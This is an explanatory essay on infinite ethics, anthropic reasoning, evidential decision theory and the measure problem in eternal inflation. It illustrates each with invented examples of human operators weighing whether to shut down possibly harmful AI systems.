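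### Whether SIA is in good company

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who prefers SIA to SSA, thinks these problems count less against SIA than they seem to. In a passage that *Breaking The Fourth Wall* quotes, he says that SIA's difficulties with Pascal's mugging and infinity closely resemble those of expected utility theory and totalism, the view that a population's value is the sum of its members' welfare. People still use those theories in ordinary cases, and he considers them "good (or at least, respectable) company".

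Under SIA, the total that fails to converge is the expected number of operators, and a totalist who gave every operator one unit of welfare would get the same sum. But SIA and expected utility don't always fail together. When all the operators share a single AI with payoffs of +10 and −100, expected utility is −26.7, while SIA still gives no probability that the system is safe. When a single operator's AI affects 2ᵏ people, SIA gives ordinary probabilities, but expected utility breaks down. Bounding utility therefore fixes the problem for the policy view but not for SIA.

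*Breaking The Fourth Wall* reports a more specific objection from the physicist Aron Wall. He says that paradoxical results in a certain situation are a more serious problem for a theory if it also implies that you are in that situation. The post tries to answer this by arguing that infinitely many people are at least possible, so everyone needs some way of reasoning about them, and it makes no difference whether SIA treats them as possible or actual.

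It can make a big difference to a practical decision, though. An operator with bounded utility who gives the coin tosses a one-in-a-million chance can almost ignore them when deciding what to do, even without a good theory of them. An SIA operator with the same starting probability becomes certain of them, so she can't decide how likely her own system is to be harmful until she has such a theory or finds a firm limit on the number of copies.

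## Infinitely many AI systems in an infinite universe

In the coin-toss examples, every possible world had a finite number of operators. Suppose instead that one world has infinitely many operators. Infinitely many of their AIs are safe, infinitely many are harmful, and no operator can tell which kind she has. The works discussed below are about infinite worlds in general, and the shutdown examples are invented.

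Bostrom points out that black holes emit matter at random, so each has a minute chance of emitting a human brain in any given state. If space is infinite and contains infinitely many black holes, they would produce every possible human observation infinitely often. They would also produce small surroundings such as tables and measuring instruments, and presumably a control room with an AI in it. So even if an operator has excellent evidence that her AI is safe, infinitely many operators with harmful AIs would have the same evidence. Bostrom replies that she can ignore these freak observers because they are a tiny minority. But he makes this argument only for a finite number of observers, and it isn't obvious how one infinite group can be a minority of another.

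### Two lists of the same AIs

Suppose again that running a safe AI is worth +10, running a harmful one −100, and shutdown 0. One way to list the AIs is to repeat a pattern of 19 safe ones followed by a harmful one. Each block of 20 is worth 190 − 100 = 90, so the average payoff of running approaches +4.5. A second list of the same AIs puts only four safe ones before each harmful one. Each block of five is worth 40 − 100 = −60, so the average approaches −12.

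Both lists contain every AI exactly once. The thousandth harmful AI is in position 20,000 on the first list and position 5,000 on the second, but neither list runs out of safe AIs. Listing the same AIs in other orders can produce any average between −100 and +10.

The total also depends on the list, rising without limit on the first and falling without limit on the second. If a list puts ten safe AIs before each harmful one, the total rises to 100, falls back to 0, and repeats this forever. Unlike the series in the coin-toss example, this one has no finite total in any order, because the individual payoffs never get smaller.

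### Counting outwards from a point

The AIs' positions in space may provide a reason to prefer one list. An operator could count the AIs within a certain distance of a starting point, then keep increasing that distance. If one AI in 20 is harmful in every large region, the average approaches +4.5. She could still make the second list, but she would have to keep adding harmful AIs from farther away before safe ones nearby.

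In flat space, the average does not depend on the starting point. Moving it changes only a layer near the surface of a large sphere, and that layer's share of the volume shrinks as the sphere grows. The total, however, can depend on the starting point. Suppose AIs are spaced one light-year apart along a line, and running one is worth −1 to the left of a marker and +1 to the right. An interval that grows in both directions from the marker always has a total of about 0. If it grows from a point 50 light-years to the right instead, its total stays at about 100 once it reaches the marker.

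In an open universe, where space has negative curvature, even the average can depend on the starting point, because much of a large sphere's volume lies near its surface. Suppose a plane divides such a universe into a half where every AI is safe and a half where every AI is harmful, with the same density of AIs throughout. If the starting point is one curvature radius inside the safe half, the harmful share of the count approaches about 12 percent as the sphere grows, and running is worth about −3.1 on average. If it is two curvature radii inside, the share approaches about 1.8 percent, and running is worth about +8.0. In flat space, the share would approach 50 percent from any starting point.

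The shape of the regions can matter even in flat space. For example, the harmful AIs might fill two opposite cones that start at the Earth and take up 5 percent of every sphere centered on it. In regions shaped like a rugby ball, twice as long in the direction of the cones as they are wide, about 16 percent of the AIs are harmful. The average value of running falls from +4.5 for the spheres to −8.1 for these regions.

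*A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith, 2022) describes a rule proposed by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan in 1997 that excludes the rugby balls. Their regions may start with any bounded shape but must grow at the same rate in all directions, so even a long, thin region becomes nearly round. Under this approach, called expansionism, one world is better than another if its lead in total value eventually stays above some fixed positive amount in every such expansion. Relativity complicates the rule because observers in relative motion disagree about lengths, and therefore about which regions are round. Boundaries in time cause further problems, covered in the next section.

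### One AI or all of them

An operator who shuts down one AI makes a finite difference to an infinite world, but if every operator in the same position follows the same policy, their combined difference is infinite. Suppose space is flat, one in 20 AIs in every large region is harmful, and there is one operator for every million cubic light-years. The table shows the value of running compared with shutting down.

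| Method | One operator runs her AI | Every operator runs her AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain total for the world | No definite difference | Undefined |
| Sum of the differences, in no particular order | +4.5 | Undefined |
| Sum of the differences in growing spheres | +4.5 | Rises without limit |
| Value per million cubic light-years | 0 | +4.5 |

The total gains and the total losses are both infinite, so subtracting one from the other gives no answer. Declaring that they cancel out to zero would make running every AI exactly as good as shutting every one down, whatever the proportion of harmful ones. Carlsmith finds the general idea horrifying, because it gives the same value to infinitely many people in eternal bliss who each get one speck of dust in their eye as to infinitely many people under eternal torture who each get one lick of a lollipop.

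Value per unit of volume works for judging the policy but gives a single operator no reason to care what she does. It can also give no weight to infinitely many disasters. Suppose one harmful AI is within a light-year of the Earth, another is between one and two light-years away, another is between two and four, and so on, with the distance doubling each time. Running them all causes infinite harm, but the harm per unit of volume approaches zero as the volume grows.

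### Infinitarian paralysis

In 2011, Bostrom argued that in an infinite world, anyone who judges actions by the total value of the resulting world would have no basis for choosing between them. If infinitely many people elsewhere have good lives, adding 10 to the infinite total, or subtracting 100 from it, leaves it unchanged. An operator who cares only about that total would have no reason to shut her AI down, even if it were about to kill a million people. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom thought this was a reason to reject such theories unless someone solved the problem.

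The difficulty extends beyond strict utilitarians. Carlsmith notes that it also affects prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worst off before adding up. Hayden Wilkinson extends it to people who care about total value only when rights, duties and special relationships are not at stake. They would normally say that you should save five strangers rather than one because the outcome contains more good, but in an infinite world neither outcome contains more good than the other. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2022) examines the threat this poses to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. If the future is infinitely valuable anyway, even vast improvements might not make the world better.

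Carlsmith's answer is to count the good an action adds or removes and ignore the total. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, state a principle of this kind precisely. One outcome is better than another if the total gain to people who are better off in it is greater than the total loss to people who are worse off in it. For an operator with a safe AI, running it instead of shutting it down brings a gain of 10 and no loss, so running it is better whatever is happening in distant galaxies.

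Bostrom considered this reply and raised two objections. First, a consequentialist who accepts it has to do good even when doing so doesn't make the world better, which seems contrary to the point of consequentialism. Second, the reply doesn't help with actions whose effects are themselves infinite. The first objection doesn't trouble Carlsmith, who is content to help people even if that doesn't change the value of the universe. He agrees with the second but considers it a separate and harder problem. Tarsney and Wilkinson similarly argue that many ways of extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds allow us to reason as if only the part we can predictably affect existed, but that the possibility of infinite effects remains a serious problem.

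The reply is enough for an operator who controls one AI. It doesn't settle the policy, because running the AIs gives infinite total gains to people near safe ones, while shutting them down prevents infinite total losses to people near harmful ones. Hong and Russell's principle doesn't apply when both sums are infinite. If only a million of the AIs were harmful, the principle would favour running them all, because the gains would be infinite and the losses finite.

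Bostrom's own proposal uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. As Carlsmith explains it, you add up the payoffs in order, record the total after each one, and treat the infinite sequence of totals as a single number. If one operator gains 10, every later total rises by 10, so the sequence represents a larger number. But someone has to decide which infinite sets of positions count as "large" when comparing two sequences. With ten safe AIs before each harmful one, the totals cycle through 10, 20 and so on up to 100, then 0. Depending on that decision, the policy of running could be worth any of these eleven amounts. Carlsmith can't find any ethical reason to choose one over another.

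### Pareto principles and rearranging people

Counting outwards makes the value of a policy depend on where people are, which seems irrelevant to how well their lives go. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, argues for comparing worlds by what happens to people instead. She defends the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. But this conflicts with another plausible principle, anonymity, under which two worlds are equally good if you can pair each person in one with an equally well-off person in the other, leaving nobody out.

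Suppose one shutdown policy protects every fourth person in a numbered population, and another protects every second person, including everyone the first protects. By Pareto, the second policy is better. But each policy leaves infinitely many people protected and infinitely many unprotected, so each person under one policy can be paired with someone in the same position under the other, and anonymity makes the policies equally good. Carlsmith also describes a world with one person at every whole-number level of welfare, negative and positive. If everyone gains one unit, the world still has one person at every level, so by anonymity it is no better. By the same reasoning, lowering everyone's welfare by a million units would make the world no worse.

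Carlsmith somewhat reluctantly rejects anonymity. A world with the same pattern of welfare but entirely different people would seem as good as the original world, and also as good as the one where everyone had gained a unit. It can't be equal to both, because by Pareto the world where everyone gained a unit is better than the original.

Askell doesn't need full anonymity to get a striking result. She combines Pareto with three other assumptions:

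- If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- It is possible to rearrange the people in a pair of worlds without changing any of the worlds' other qualities.
- If one world is at least as good as another, the same holds for any pair of worlds with exactly the same qualities.

She proves that most infinite worlds are then incomparable, which means that neither is at least as good as the other. An example with four policies shows how the assumptions produce this result:

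| Policy | People it protects |
|---|---|
| A | Odd-numbered people: 1, 3, 5, … |
| B | Even-numbered people: 2, 4, 6, … |
| C | Every fourth person: 1, 5, 9, … |
| D | Everyone whom C leaves out |

Suppose A is at least as good as B. Swapping the odd-numbered and even-numbered people reverses the two policies and changes only who is who, so B must also be at least as good as A, which makes them equal. C and D must be equal too, since they also protect two infinite groups that together include everyone, and differ only in who is in each group. But D protects everyone B does and more, so D is better than B. Likewise, A is better than C. Since A equals B and C equals D, D would have to be better than itself, which is impossible. A therefore can't be at least as good as B, and the same argument shows that B can't be at least as good as A. C and D are also incomparable, even though D appears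 to protect three times as many people.

Under these assumptions, the operators can't use the ratio of safe to harmful AIs to decide whether to run every AI or shut them all down. By rearranging who has a safe AI and who has a harmful one, we can turn a world with 19 safe AIs for each harmful one along the list into a world with only four safe AIs for each harmful one. Everyone's payoff from shutdown is still 0, so any verdict for the first world must also hold for the second. But the assumptions don't by themselves make running every AI incomparable with shutting them all down.

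*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) credits Askell with the related result that no complete ranking can satisfy both Pareto and indifference to rearrangement. It examines how many worlds a partial ranking can still compare. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Askell said giving up one of the assumptions could affect ethics in finite cases too. She considered the problem important but not urgent.

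### What expansionism costs

Expansionists can use the ratio because they take positions into account. Frank Arntzenius extended Vallentyne and Kagan's rule to uncertain outcomes by replacing the actual value at each place with its expected value. If each AI independently has a 5 percent chance of being harmful, running it has an expected value of 4.5 at every operator's location. The sum grows as the region expands, so the operators should run their AIs. At 10 percent, the expected value at each location is −1, so the operators should shut their AIs down. They don't have to know which AIs are harmful, but they need some reason to use 5 percent rather than 10.

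The method also makes it extremely valuable to move people closer together. Carlsmith imagines an infinite line of happy planets that never interact. If someone moved them all an inch closer, every large enough region would contain more happy planets than before. Expansionism would justify adding any finite number of miserable planets to achieve this, even though nobody on the happy planets would notice the move. Value per unit of volume has the same problem, because doubling all distances would reduce it to an eighth without making anyone's life worse.

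Expansionism can also violate Pareto. In an example from Askell's thesis that Carlsmith discusses, the same people live on an infinite chain of islands in two possible worlds. On each island, three out of every four people are happy in the world called Balmy, while three out of four are sad in Blustery. The people live on different islands in the two worlds, arranged so that an infinite group is happier in Blustery and no one is worse off. Pareto therefore favors Blustery, but expansionists prefer Balmy because it has more happiness in every region. Askell gives priority to how the people fare and rejects expansionism.

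Sometimes the answer depends on how quickly a region grows in space compared with time. In a case adapted from one that Carlsmith takes from James Cain, an infinite row of people are all happy at first. A harmful AI makes person 1 miserable forever on day 1, person 2 miserable forever on day 2, and so on. On any day, only finitely many people are miserable, but every person has only finitely many happy days. About 12.5 percent of the days people live through are miserable if we count four new people for each new day, but about 87.5 percent are if we count one new person every four days. Carlsmith thinks people matter more than times, so he would rather live in the reverse of this world, where everyone starts out miserable and people become happy one by one.

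Comparing places across worlds is also difficult if the worlds have different kinds of space. Wilkinson replies that the outcomes of a real choice always share the same past, so we can identify a future place in each by its distances from past events. Carlsmith answers that we can't be certain which kind of space we live in, and that future technology might create separate universes whose places don't correspond to any in ours. He compares two gambles over worlds with two kinds of space, A and B. The first has a 99 percent chance of an A-world where everyone is at −1 and a 1 percent chance of a B-world where everyone is at 2. The second has a 99 percent chance of an A-world where everyone is at 2 and a 1 percent chance of a B-world where everyone is at −1. The second looks far better, but Arntzenius's method can't compare them because it needs an expected value for each place.

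Hong and Russell present a problem that remains even when everyone stays in one place. A hotel has infinitely many guests, divided into a red team and a blue team. Each team has groups of 2, 16, 512 and so on, with 2 to the power of *n*² people in group *n*. There are two possible games:

- In the first, a coin toss selects a team, and then someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss *n*, everyone in group *n* of the selected team gets a cake.
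- In the second, there is no selection. If the first heads comes on toss *n* + 1, everyone in group *n* of both teams gets a cake. If it comes on the first toss, nobody does.

Every guest has the same chance of a cake in both games, so Arntzenius's method gives no reason to prefer either. But the first game always gives out more cakes. If the first heads comes on toss 3, for example, the first game gives out 512 cakes and the second gives out 32. Hong and Russell prove a general conflict between judging gambles person by person and judging them by how they turn out. The conflict doesn't depend on utilitarianism or on maximising expected value, and they find all the consistent ways of resolving it quite radical.

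### Choices that are evidence about other choices

Carlsmith points out that, in an infinite universe, an operator who follows evidential decision theory can't avoid these problems by considering only the AI she controls. He imagines someone deciding whether to donate $5,000 to save a life or spend it on a family holiday. If infinitely many people very similar to her face the same choice, her donation is strong evidence that they donate too. An evidential decision theorist treats it as saving infinitely many lives and giving up infinitely many holidays. Similarly, the operator treats her decision to run her AI as a decision for all the operators who reason as she does, which is also how the policy view treats it.

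She might reject evidential decision theory without being certain that it is wrong. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), by William MacAskill and colleagues, argues that an altruistic person in this position should often follow it anyway. Its first premise is that someone unsure which of two theories is right should consider how much is at stake under each, as well as how likely each is to be right. Its second is that people who make similar decisions elsewhere raise the stakes under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory.

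Suppose a developer has already predicted, with 90 percent accuracy, whether an operator will shut down her AI. If the developer predicted shutdown, it installed a safeguard worth 10 units to the public. Running the AI adds 1 unit with or without the safeguard. A causal decision theorist runs the AI because her choice can't affect whether the safeguard was installed. An evidential decision theorist expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 units from shutdown and 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2 from running, so she prefers shutdown by 7 units.

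If *e* is the operator's credence in evidential decision theory, weighing the stakes favours shutdown when 7*e* > 1 − *e*, that is, when *e* is above 12.5 percent. Now suppose she is one of 1,000 operators who face the same kind of choice in separate places and always decide alike. Shutdown then gains 7,000 units under evidential decision theory, while running the system still gains only 1 under causal decision theory, so a credence of about 0.014 percent in evidential decision theory is enough to favour shutdown.

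With infinitely many such operators, any credence above zero is enough. This makes the wager much stronger, but it also means the credences no longer affect the decision. An operator who is 99.9999 percent sure that causal decision theory is right should act as if it were certainly wrong. Measuring value per unit of volume doesn't make the credences matter again, because her own gain of 1 unit then adds zero.

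The wager can also have no definite result in an infinite universe. Suppose some operators tend to do the opposite of what she does. If 1,000 operators decide as she does and 100 do the opposite, shutting down still has a net advantage of 7 × 900 = 6,300 units under evidential decision theory. If there are infinitely many of each, the net advantage depends on the order in which she lists them. She can compare their densities in space instead, but then she has to accept the drawbacks of expansionism.

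The original choice between +10 and −100 has this problem even if everyone decides alike. Under causal decision theory, running one AI with a 5 percent chance of harm is worth 4.5. Under evidential decision theory, running it brings infinite gains and infinite losses, which have no definite total unless they are added in a specified order. As in the St. Petersburg examples, even a tiny credence in evidential decision theory leaves the overall value of running the AI undefined. The operator could instead follow whichever theory she finds more probable and ignore the stakes under the other, but she would then also have to ignore those stakes in finite cases where they seem to matter.

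## Delayed harm in an eternally inflating universe

Counting outwards gives a stable average in flat space, but counting only events before a cutoff date can behave differently. If the universe produces new regions at an ever faster rate, most deciders who live before any given cutoff live shortly before it. Many of the harms they cause will come after the cutoff and go uncounted, so the rule gives delayed harms too little weight, or at least less than immediate gains.

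Suppose running an AI system brings an immediate gain of 10 and a 20 percent chance of losing 100 later, while shutting it down is worth 0. If the operator counts the loss in full, running the system is worth 10 − 20 = −10, and she should shut it down. But if the later outcome falls inside the boundary for only 40 percent of deciders, the expected loss drops from 20 to 8. Running the system is then worth +2, and she should let it run. The physicists discussed below were trying to predict what astronomers observe and did not apply their work to shutdown decisions.

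### How inflation becomes eternal

During inflation, space is in an unstable high-energy state called a false vacuum. In *Eternal inflation and its implications*, Guth compares its decay to that of a radioactive substance, except that the false vacuum also expands, much faster than it decays. Inflation therefore ends in one place after another, each becoming a "pocket universe" with its own big bang, while the total volume still inflating continues to grow.

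In each round of Guth's simplified picture, every inflating region triples in length while a third of it decays. The first round leaves one pocket universe and two inflating regions, each as large as the original. The second adds two pocket universes and leaves four inflating regions. After ten rounds there are 1,023 pocket universes, 512 of which formed in the last round. After twenty there are more than a million, and again about half formed in the last round.

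In other models, the energy field that drives inflation rolls slowly down a slope, and inflation stops when the field nears the bottom. Quantum fluctuations can push the field back up. In the time it takes lengths to grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), one region becomes about 20 regions of the original size. If each has more than a 1 in 20 chance of moving up the slope, the number of inflating regions tends to rise and inflation never ends. For these reasons, Guth thinks almost all inflation is eternal. *Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025) argues that the usual argument mistakes quantum uncertainty for real random jumps in the field. But inflation can still be eternal in theories where quantum states collapse spontaneously, because those theories do contain random jumps.

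How an operator counts observers may also affect how confident she is that she lives in such a universe. Freivogel (2011) argues in *Making predictions in the multiverse* that if eternal inflation has any chance of occurring, we should assume it happened in our past, because it produces infinitely many observations and the alternative produces only finitely many. SIA leads to this preference for infinite worlds, as Gunter noted, but someone who uses SSA need not share it.

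### The measure problem

Anything possible happens infinitely often in an eternally inflating universe. In *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010) ask why winning the lottery should still count as unlikely if infinitely many people win and infinitely many lose. The problem of defining probabilities in such a universe is called the measure problem. Listing the pocket universes in the order they formed doesn't solve it, because observers can disagree about which of two formed first.

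Cosmologists therefore choose a clock for the whole universe, count events up to a cutoff time, and let the cutoff increase without limit. *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011) explains that the choice of clock matters so much because the number of events grows exponentially. Most of the counted events therefore always happen shortly before the cutoff, and a different clock includes a different set of these recent events.

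To apply the proper-time cutoff, cosmologists imagine ordinary clocks drifting freely out of a finite starting region and count everything that happens before the clocks reach a certain reading.

The scale-factor cutoff uses clocks that measure expansion instead of seconds. They advance by one unit whenever the space around them stretches by a factor of *e*, so they run quickly in a rapidly inflating region and slowly in ours. *4-volume cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2019) points out a difficulty with contracting regions, where such a clock would run backwards.

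The causal-patch cutoff follows a single path through spacetime to its end and counts only events that could have sent a signal to that endpoint. It needs no universal clock. As space expands, galaxies drift out of the patch, and nothing that happens in them afterwards counts. Bousso and colleagues note that, with suitable starting conditions, this cutoff is equivalent to one based on another universal clock, called light-cone time.

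### The cutoff as a discount rate

In Guth's picture, a cutoff in time can change the shutdown decision. Suppose every pocket universe has one operator, who starts her AI as soon as the pocket forms, and any harm comes one round later. (Operators would take billions of years to evolve, but an equal wait for all of them wouldn't affect the result.) After ten rounds, 1,023 operators have started their AIs, but only the 511 from earlier rounds have run them long enough for harm to occur. About half the losses come before the cutoff, so running is worth roughly 10 − 10 = 0. With a delay of two rounds, about a quarter come before the cutoff and running is worth +5. A later cutoff doesn't change these proportions, because the number of new operators keeps growing at the same exponential rate.

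In general, let N(t) be the number of operators who have decided before time t, and suppose it grows in proportion to e^(γt), where γ is the growth rate. If the harm comes after a delay D, it falls before the cutoff only for operators who decided before t − D. Their share of the total is

N(t − D)/N(t) = e^(−γD).

This doesn't depend on t, so moving the cutoff later never brings the share closer to 1. Bousso and colleagues derive the same factor by comparing births with deaths. For the operator, running is worth

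10 − 20e^(−γD).

The value is zero when γD is about 0.69, which makes D the time in which the number of operators doubles. It reaches +2 when γD is about 0.92.

The growth rate γ therefore acts as a discount rate, which favours early payoffs whether they come from running the AI or from shutting it down. If running an AI loses 10 units of value now and has a 20 percent chance of gaining 100 later, its expected value is +10 without discounting but −2 when the later payoff gets only 40 percent of its full weight.

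The cutoff eventually passes every date, so every loss is eventually counted. If an operator instead added the AIs one at a time, including all the consequences of each, the average would be −10. The two results differ only because of the order of counting, as with the two lists of safe and harmful AIs.

The discount also depends on inflation lasting forever. If inflation stopped after a million rounds, every delayed loss would eventually occur and a complete count would give −10, whereas a cutoff could still give +2 if inflation never stopped. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010) finds a similar jump in a simple model that can change gradually from non-eternal to eternal inflation. The predictions of the proper-time and scale-factor cutoffs change abruptly at the point where inflation becomes eternal.

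### What happens to a ten-year delay

The growth rate under proper time comes from the fastest-inflating regions. Guth estimates that the false vacuum grows by a factor of *e* roughly every 10⁻³⁷ seconds, so the number of pocket universes is multiplied by e to the power of 10³⁷ every second. If a civilisation like ours needs some minimum time to develop, universes just old enough to contain one vastly outnumber those even a second older. Under this method, it is therefore almost impossible that anyone in the visible universe is a second more advanced than we are. Guth calls this the youngness paradox and thinks it shows that the method is wrong.

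Astronomical observations are stronger evidence against the proper-time cutoff. Younger universes are hotter, and the radiation left over from our big bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, cite Max Tegmark's estimate that, under this cutoff, the probability of observing a temperature below 3 kelvin would be one in 10 to the power of 10⁵⁶. They conclude that observation rules out the cutoff. Freivogel, and Bousso and colleagues, reach the same conclusion.

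An operator who used it anyway would ignore any harm ten years away. Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so the harm's weight would be e to the power of −3 × 10⁴⁵, a decimal point followed by more than 10⁴⁵ zeros. Even the destruction of the Earth would not change the result. Delayed benefits would also be discounted. If the gain of 10 arrived one second after she started the AI, a cent saved immediately by shutting the AI down would outweigh that gain.

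The other two cutoffs are much less extreme. Bousso and colleagues calculate that the expected time left before we reach the boundary is 5 billion years under the scale-factor cutoff and 5.3 billion under the causal patch. The table applies their calculations to the AI with a 20 percent chance of harm.

| Cutoff | Chance of crossing the boundary within ten years | Value of running if harm comes after ten years | Delay at which running breaks even |
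|---|---|---|---|
| Proper time | Almost exactly 1 | +10 | About 7 × 10⁻³⁸ seconds |
| Scale factor | About 2 in a billion | −9.99999996 | 3.3 billion years |
| Causal patch | About 2 in a billion | −9.99999996 | 3.7 billion years |

A ten-year delay changes the value of running the AI by only 0.00000004 under either of the last two, so the operator should still shut it down. Getting the +2 in the opening example would require a delay of about 4.5 billion years under the scale-factor cutoff.

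The age of our universe also makes it unlikely that any similar measure could heavily discount a ten-year delay. If a steady clock halved the weight of events every ten years, it would favour universes a billion years younger than ours by a factor of 2 to the power of 100 million, much like the proper-time cutoff. A discount strong enough to matter to an operator would make our old, cold universe an extraordinary coincidence.

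Even the scale-factor rate is somewhat uncertain on Earth. Bousso and colleagues note that its definition breaks down in places that aren't expanding, such as the halos of dark matter around galaxies. They use the average expansion of the universe instead, which gives only an approximate rate.

The discount could still affect decisions about the very distant future. Suppose running an AI brings an immediate gain of 50 million units but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending a civilisation that would otherwise produce one unit a year for 100 billion years. Without the discount, the expected loss is 100 million units, so running the AI has a net value of −50 million. Under the scale-factor cutoff, the 100 billion years have a total weight of only about 5 billion, which is the expected number of years left before the boundary. The expected loss falls to 5 million, and the net value rises to +45 million.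 Someone who cares greatly about the far future would therefore need to know whether the discount is legitimate.

### The Guth–Vanchurin paradox

The same discount can seem to change the odds of a fair coin. Guth and Vanchurin imagine an experimenter who tosses a coin to decide which of two people will sleep for a minute and which for an hour. Other experimenters throughout the universe do the same, and the number of experiments grows by a factor of Z during the 59 minutes between the two alarms. Each sleeper wakes without knowing how long he slept and must judge how likely it is that he slept for only a minute.

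In a count up to any cutoff time, Z people have woken from short naps for every one who has woken from a long nap, so the probability of a short nap is Z/(Z + 1), not the one half that the fair coin suggests. If Z is 4, it is 80 percent. Suppose the sleeper then goes back to bed and the experimenter wakes him just over an hour after the coin toss, however long his first nap was. Both outcomes now take the same time, and the probability returns to one half.

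This differs from Sleeping Beauty, where one result of the coin toss leads to more awakenings. Here each experiment produces one short nap and one long nap, and only their timing differs. At the rate implied by the scale-factor cutoff, Z would exceed 1 by only about two parts in 10¹⁴ over 59 minutes. That effect is too small to detect, so the paradox is about whether the method makes sense.

Guth and Vanchurin also describe a version with computers, which are much easier to copy than people. Two computers, labelled H and T, run the same program and have clocks set to the correct time, but neither can read its own label. H starts after one minute and T after an hour. Between those times, the program assigns probability one to running on H. Once both computers are on, it assigns one half. After two hours, someone deploys 100 more pairs and starts the new H computers one minute later. The probability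 of H then rises to 101/102, because 101 of the 102 running computers are labelled H. It returns to one half when the new T computers start. The probability changes because the mix of running computers changes, although every computer keeps its label.

### Whether time ends at the cutoff

Bousso and colleagues resolve the paradox by treating the cutoff as a real end of time. On their view, some people who go to sleep for an hour never wake up, because time ends first. Waking up is therefore evidence for a short nap. If every sleeper were certain to wake, they argue, waking would give no reason to change the probability of a short nap.

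They also reject the objection that moving the cutoff later would show that the endings aren't real. Suppose two civilisations grow at the same exponential rate, and everyone in them is supposed to live for one hour. In the first, births eventually stop and everyone lives out their hour. In the second, a comet suddenly kills everyone alive. Records that stop before either event look the same and include people who haven't finished their lives. Only the complete history shows whether those lives were cut short. An eternally inflating universe has no complete finite history, so Bousso and colleagues argue that the cutoff itself defines which lives and events are possible.

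They argue that you can calculate what would happen if time didn't end, but that assuming this doesn't make it true, just as forecasting tomorrow's weather on the assumption that it won't rain doesn't prevent rain. They also note that the causal patch measure correctly predicts the approximate strength of the energy now accelerating the universe's expansion only because it excludes many later observers. If it included them, it would lose its most important success.

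Guth and Vanchurin reply that the universe can be infinite before anyone chooses a way to count events in it. They describe a grid in which the laws of physics set the odds for each new step based on the steps before it. The model can continue forever, as the whole numbers do. About half of the whole numbers up to any limit would exceed it if doubled, but every whole number can be doubled. Similarly, any temporary cutoff can fall partway through many lives without ending them.

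On this view, the sleeper's odds change because results that arrive sooner are more common in any count up to a fixed date, an effect Guth and Vanchurin call time-delay bias. They show that this way of counting can be consistent without an end of time, but they don't claim to know that it is correct. They also admit that a real end of time would have the advantage of explaining why it gives the right probabilities.

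The two interpretations give different values for running the AI estimated at +2. If the cutoff is a real ending, 60 percent of operators never reach the time when harm could occur, and +2 is a reasonable estimate. If time continues, every harmful AI eventually causes its loss, and an operator who starts one should expect −10. A more complicated cutoff could also give −10. Bousso and colleagues mention one that bends around objects to include the whole history of everything that exists before the boundary, but they doubt that anyone could define it using only the shape of spacetime.

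Delaying bad news wouldn't make the AI safer. Guth and Vanchurin ask whether a physicist could influence the mass of the Higgs boson by arranging to wake after one minute if an experiment gives the mass he wants and after an hour if it doesn't. When he wakes, the odds favour the result he wanted. But at any time after the first hour, the two results are as likely as if he hadn't slept. Similarly, an operator who slept longer if her AI was harmful would change only when she learned about the harm.

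### Cosmic interest and practical decisions

None of the works cited here recommends using cutoff weights to make practical decisions. Guth and Vanchurin come closest to discussing it, and they argue that no one is obliged to do so. Someone who accepts the cutoff can still value the later years of life as much as she likes because, they write, "issues of deferred gratification are not controlled by the measure". The cutoff also doesn't change her chance of being alive at 90. The bias affects her directly only if she doesn't know how much time has passed.

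They explain the difference with bets. Suppose a sleeper called Rosencrantz bets the experimenter that he has had the long nap. He pays her $1 if he wakes after a minute, and she pays him Z dollars if he wakes after an hour. Counting payments up to a cutoff makes the bet fair, because there are Z early payments of $1 for every later payment of Z dollars. To the experimenter, who stays awake, the two results are equally likely, so she seems to lose money. But if she could invest $1 and have Z dollars 59 minutes later, the bet would be fair to her as well.

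Guth and Vanchurin prove that, for bets paid at different times, the break-even odds under the cutoff are the same as the break-even odds when the interest rate equals the growth rate of the universe. In the shutdown example with a 40 percent weight, 40 units invested now at that rate would grow to 100 by the time of the possible loss. The expected loss today is therefore 0.2 × 40 = 8, which gives the same +2 as before.

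A person making a real bet would normally use the interest rate at her own bank. If Rosencrantz only cares about having enough money for his rent an hour later, he can use that rate, and the multiverse doesn't change his answer. Suppose the AI's possible loss is purely financial and the operator can earn 3 percent a year. She would need about 74 units now to cover a loss of 100 units in ten years, so running the AI is worth about −4.9. The effect of this ordinary discounting is more than 100 million times larger than that of the scale-factor cutoff.

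Interest is a reason to discount future money, but an injury in ten years isn't less serious because there are more operators in distant pocket universes. An end of time would be a better reason to discount the injury, since it might then never happen. Bousso and colleagues don't draw this practical conclusion, and they think time is unlikely to end in our lifetime. Even if they are right about the cutoff, it would hardly affect a decision about the next ten years.

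### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, calls the measure problem unsolved. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) lists it and the youngness problem among inflation's open questions. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* argues that anyone who refuses to give more weight to the most common kinds of region must give up a popular explanation of how inflation began, that even very rare inflating regions eventually take up most of the volume.

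By 2011, Freivogel thought that only two or three distinct proposals remained, because observations had ruled out some and others had turned out to be equivalent. He warned that new evidence could easily eliminate the rest. The scale-factor cutoff was one of the remaining proposals. *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* (2008) found that the cutoff's predictions agreed well with the observed strength of the energy accelerating the universe's expansion, and that its bias towards young universes was very mild.

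Some physicists doubt the whole approach. In *Geocentric cosmology*, Noorbala and Vanchurin (2010) found that most cutoff measures break ordinary rules of probability in local experiments. In *Cosmic Logic*, Vanchurin (2015) suggests that the paradoxes may mean either that the standard model of eternal inflation is incomplete or that cutoffs are the wrong way to get probabilities from it. He thinks nobody can tell which until cosmologists have a formal system for reasoning about such universes.

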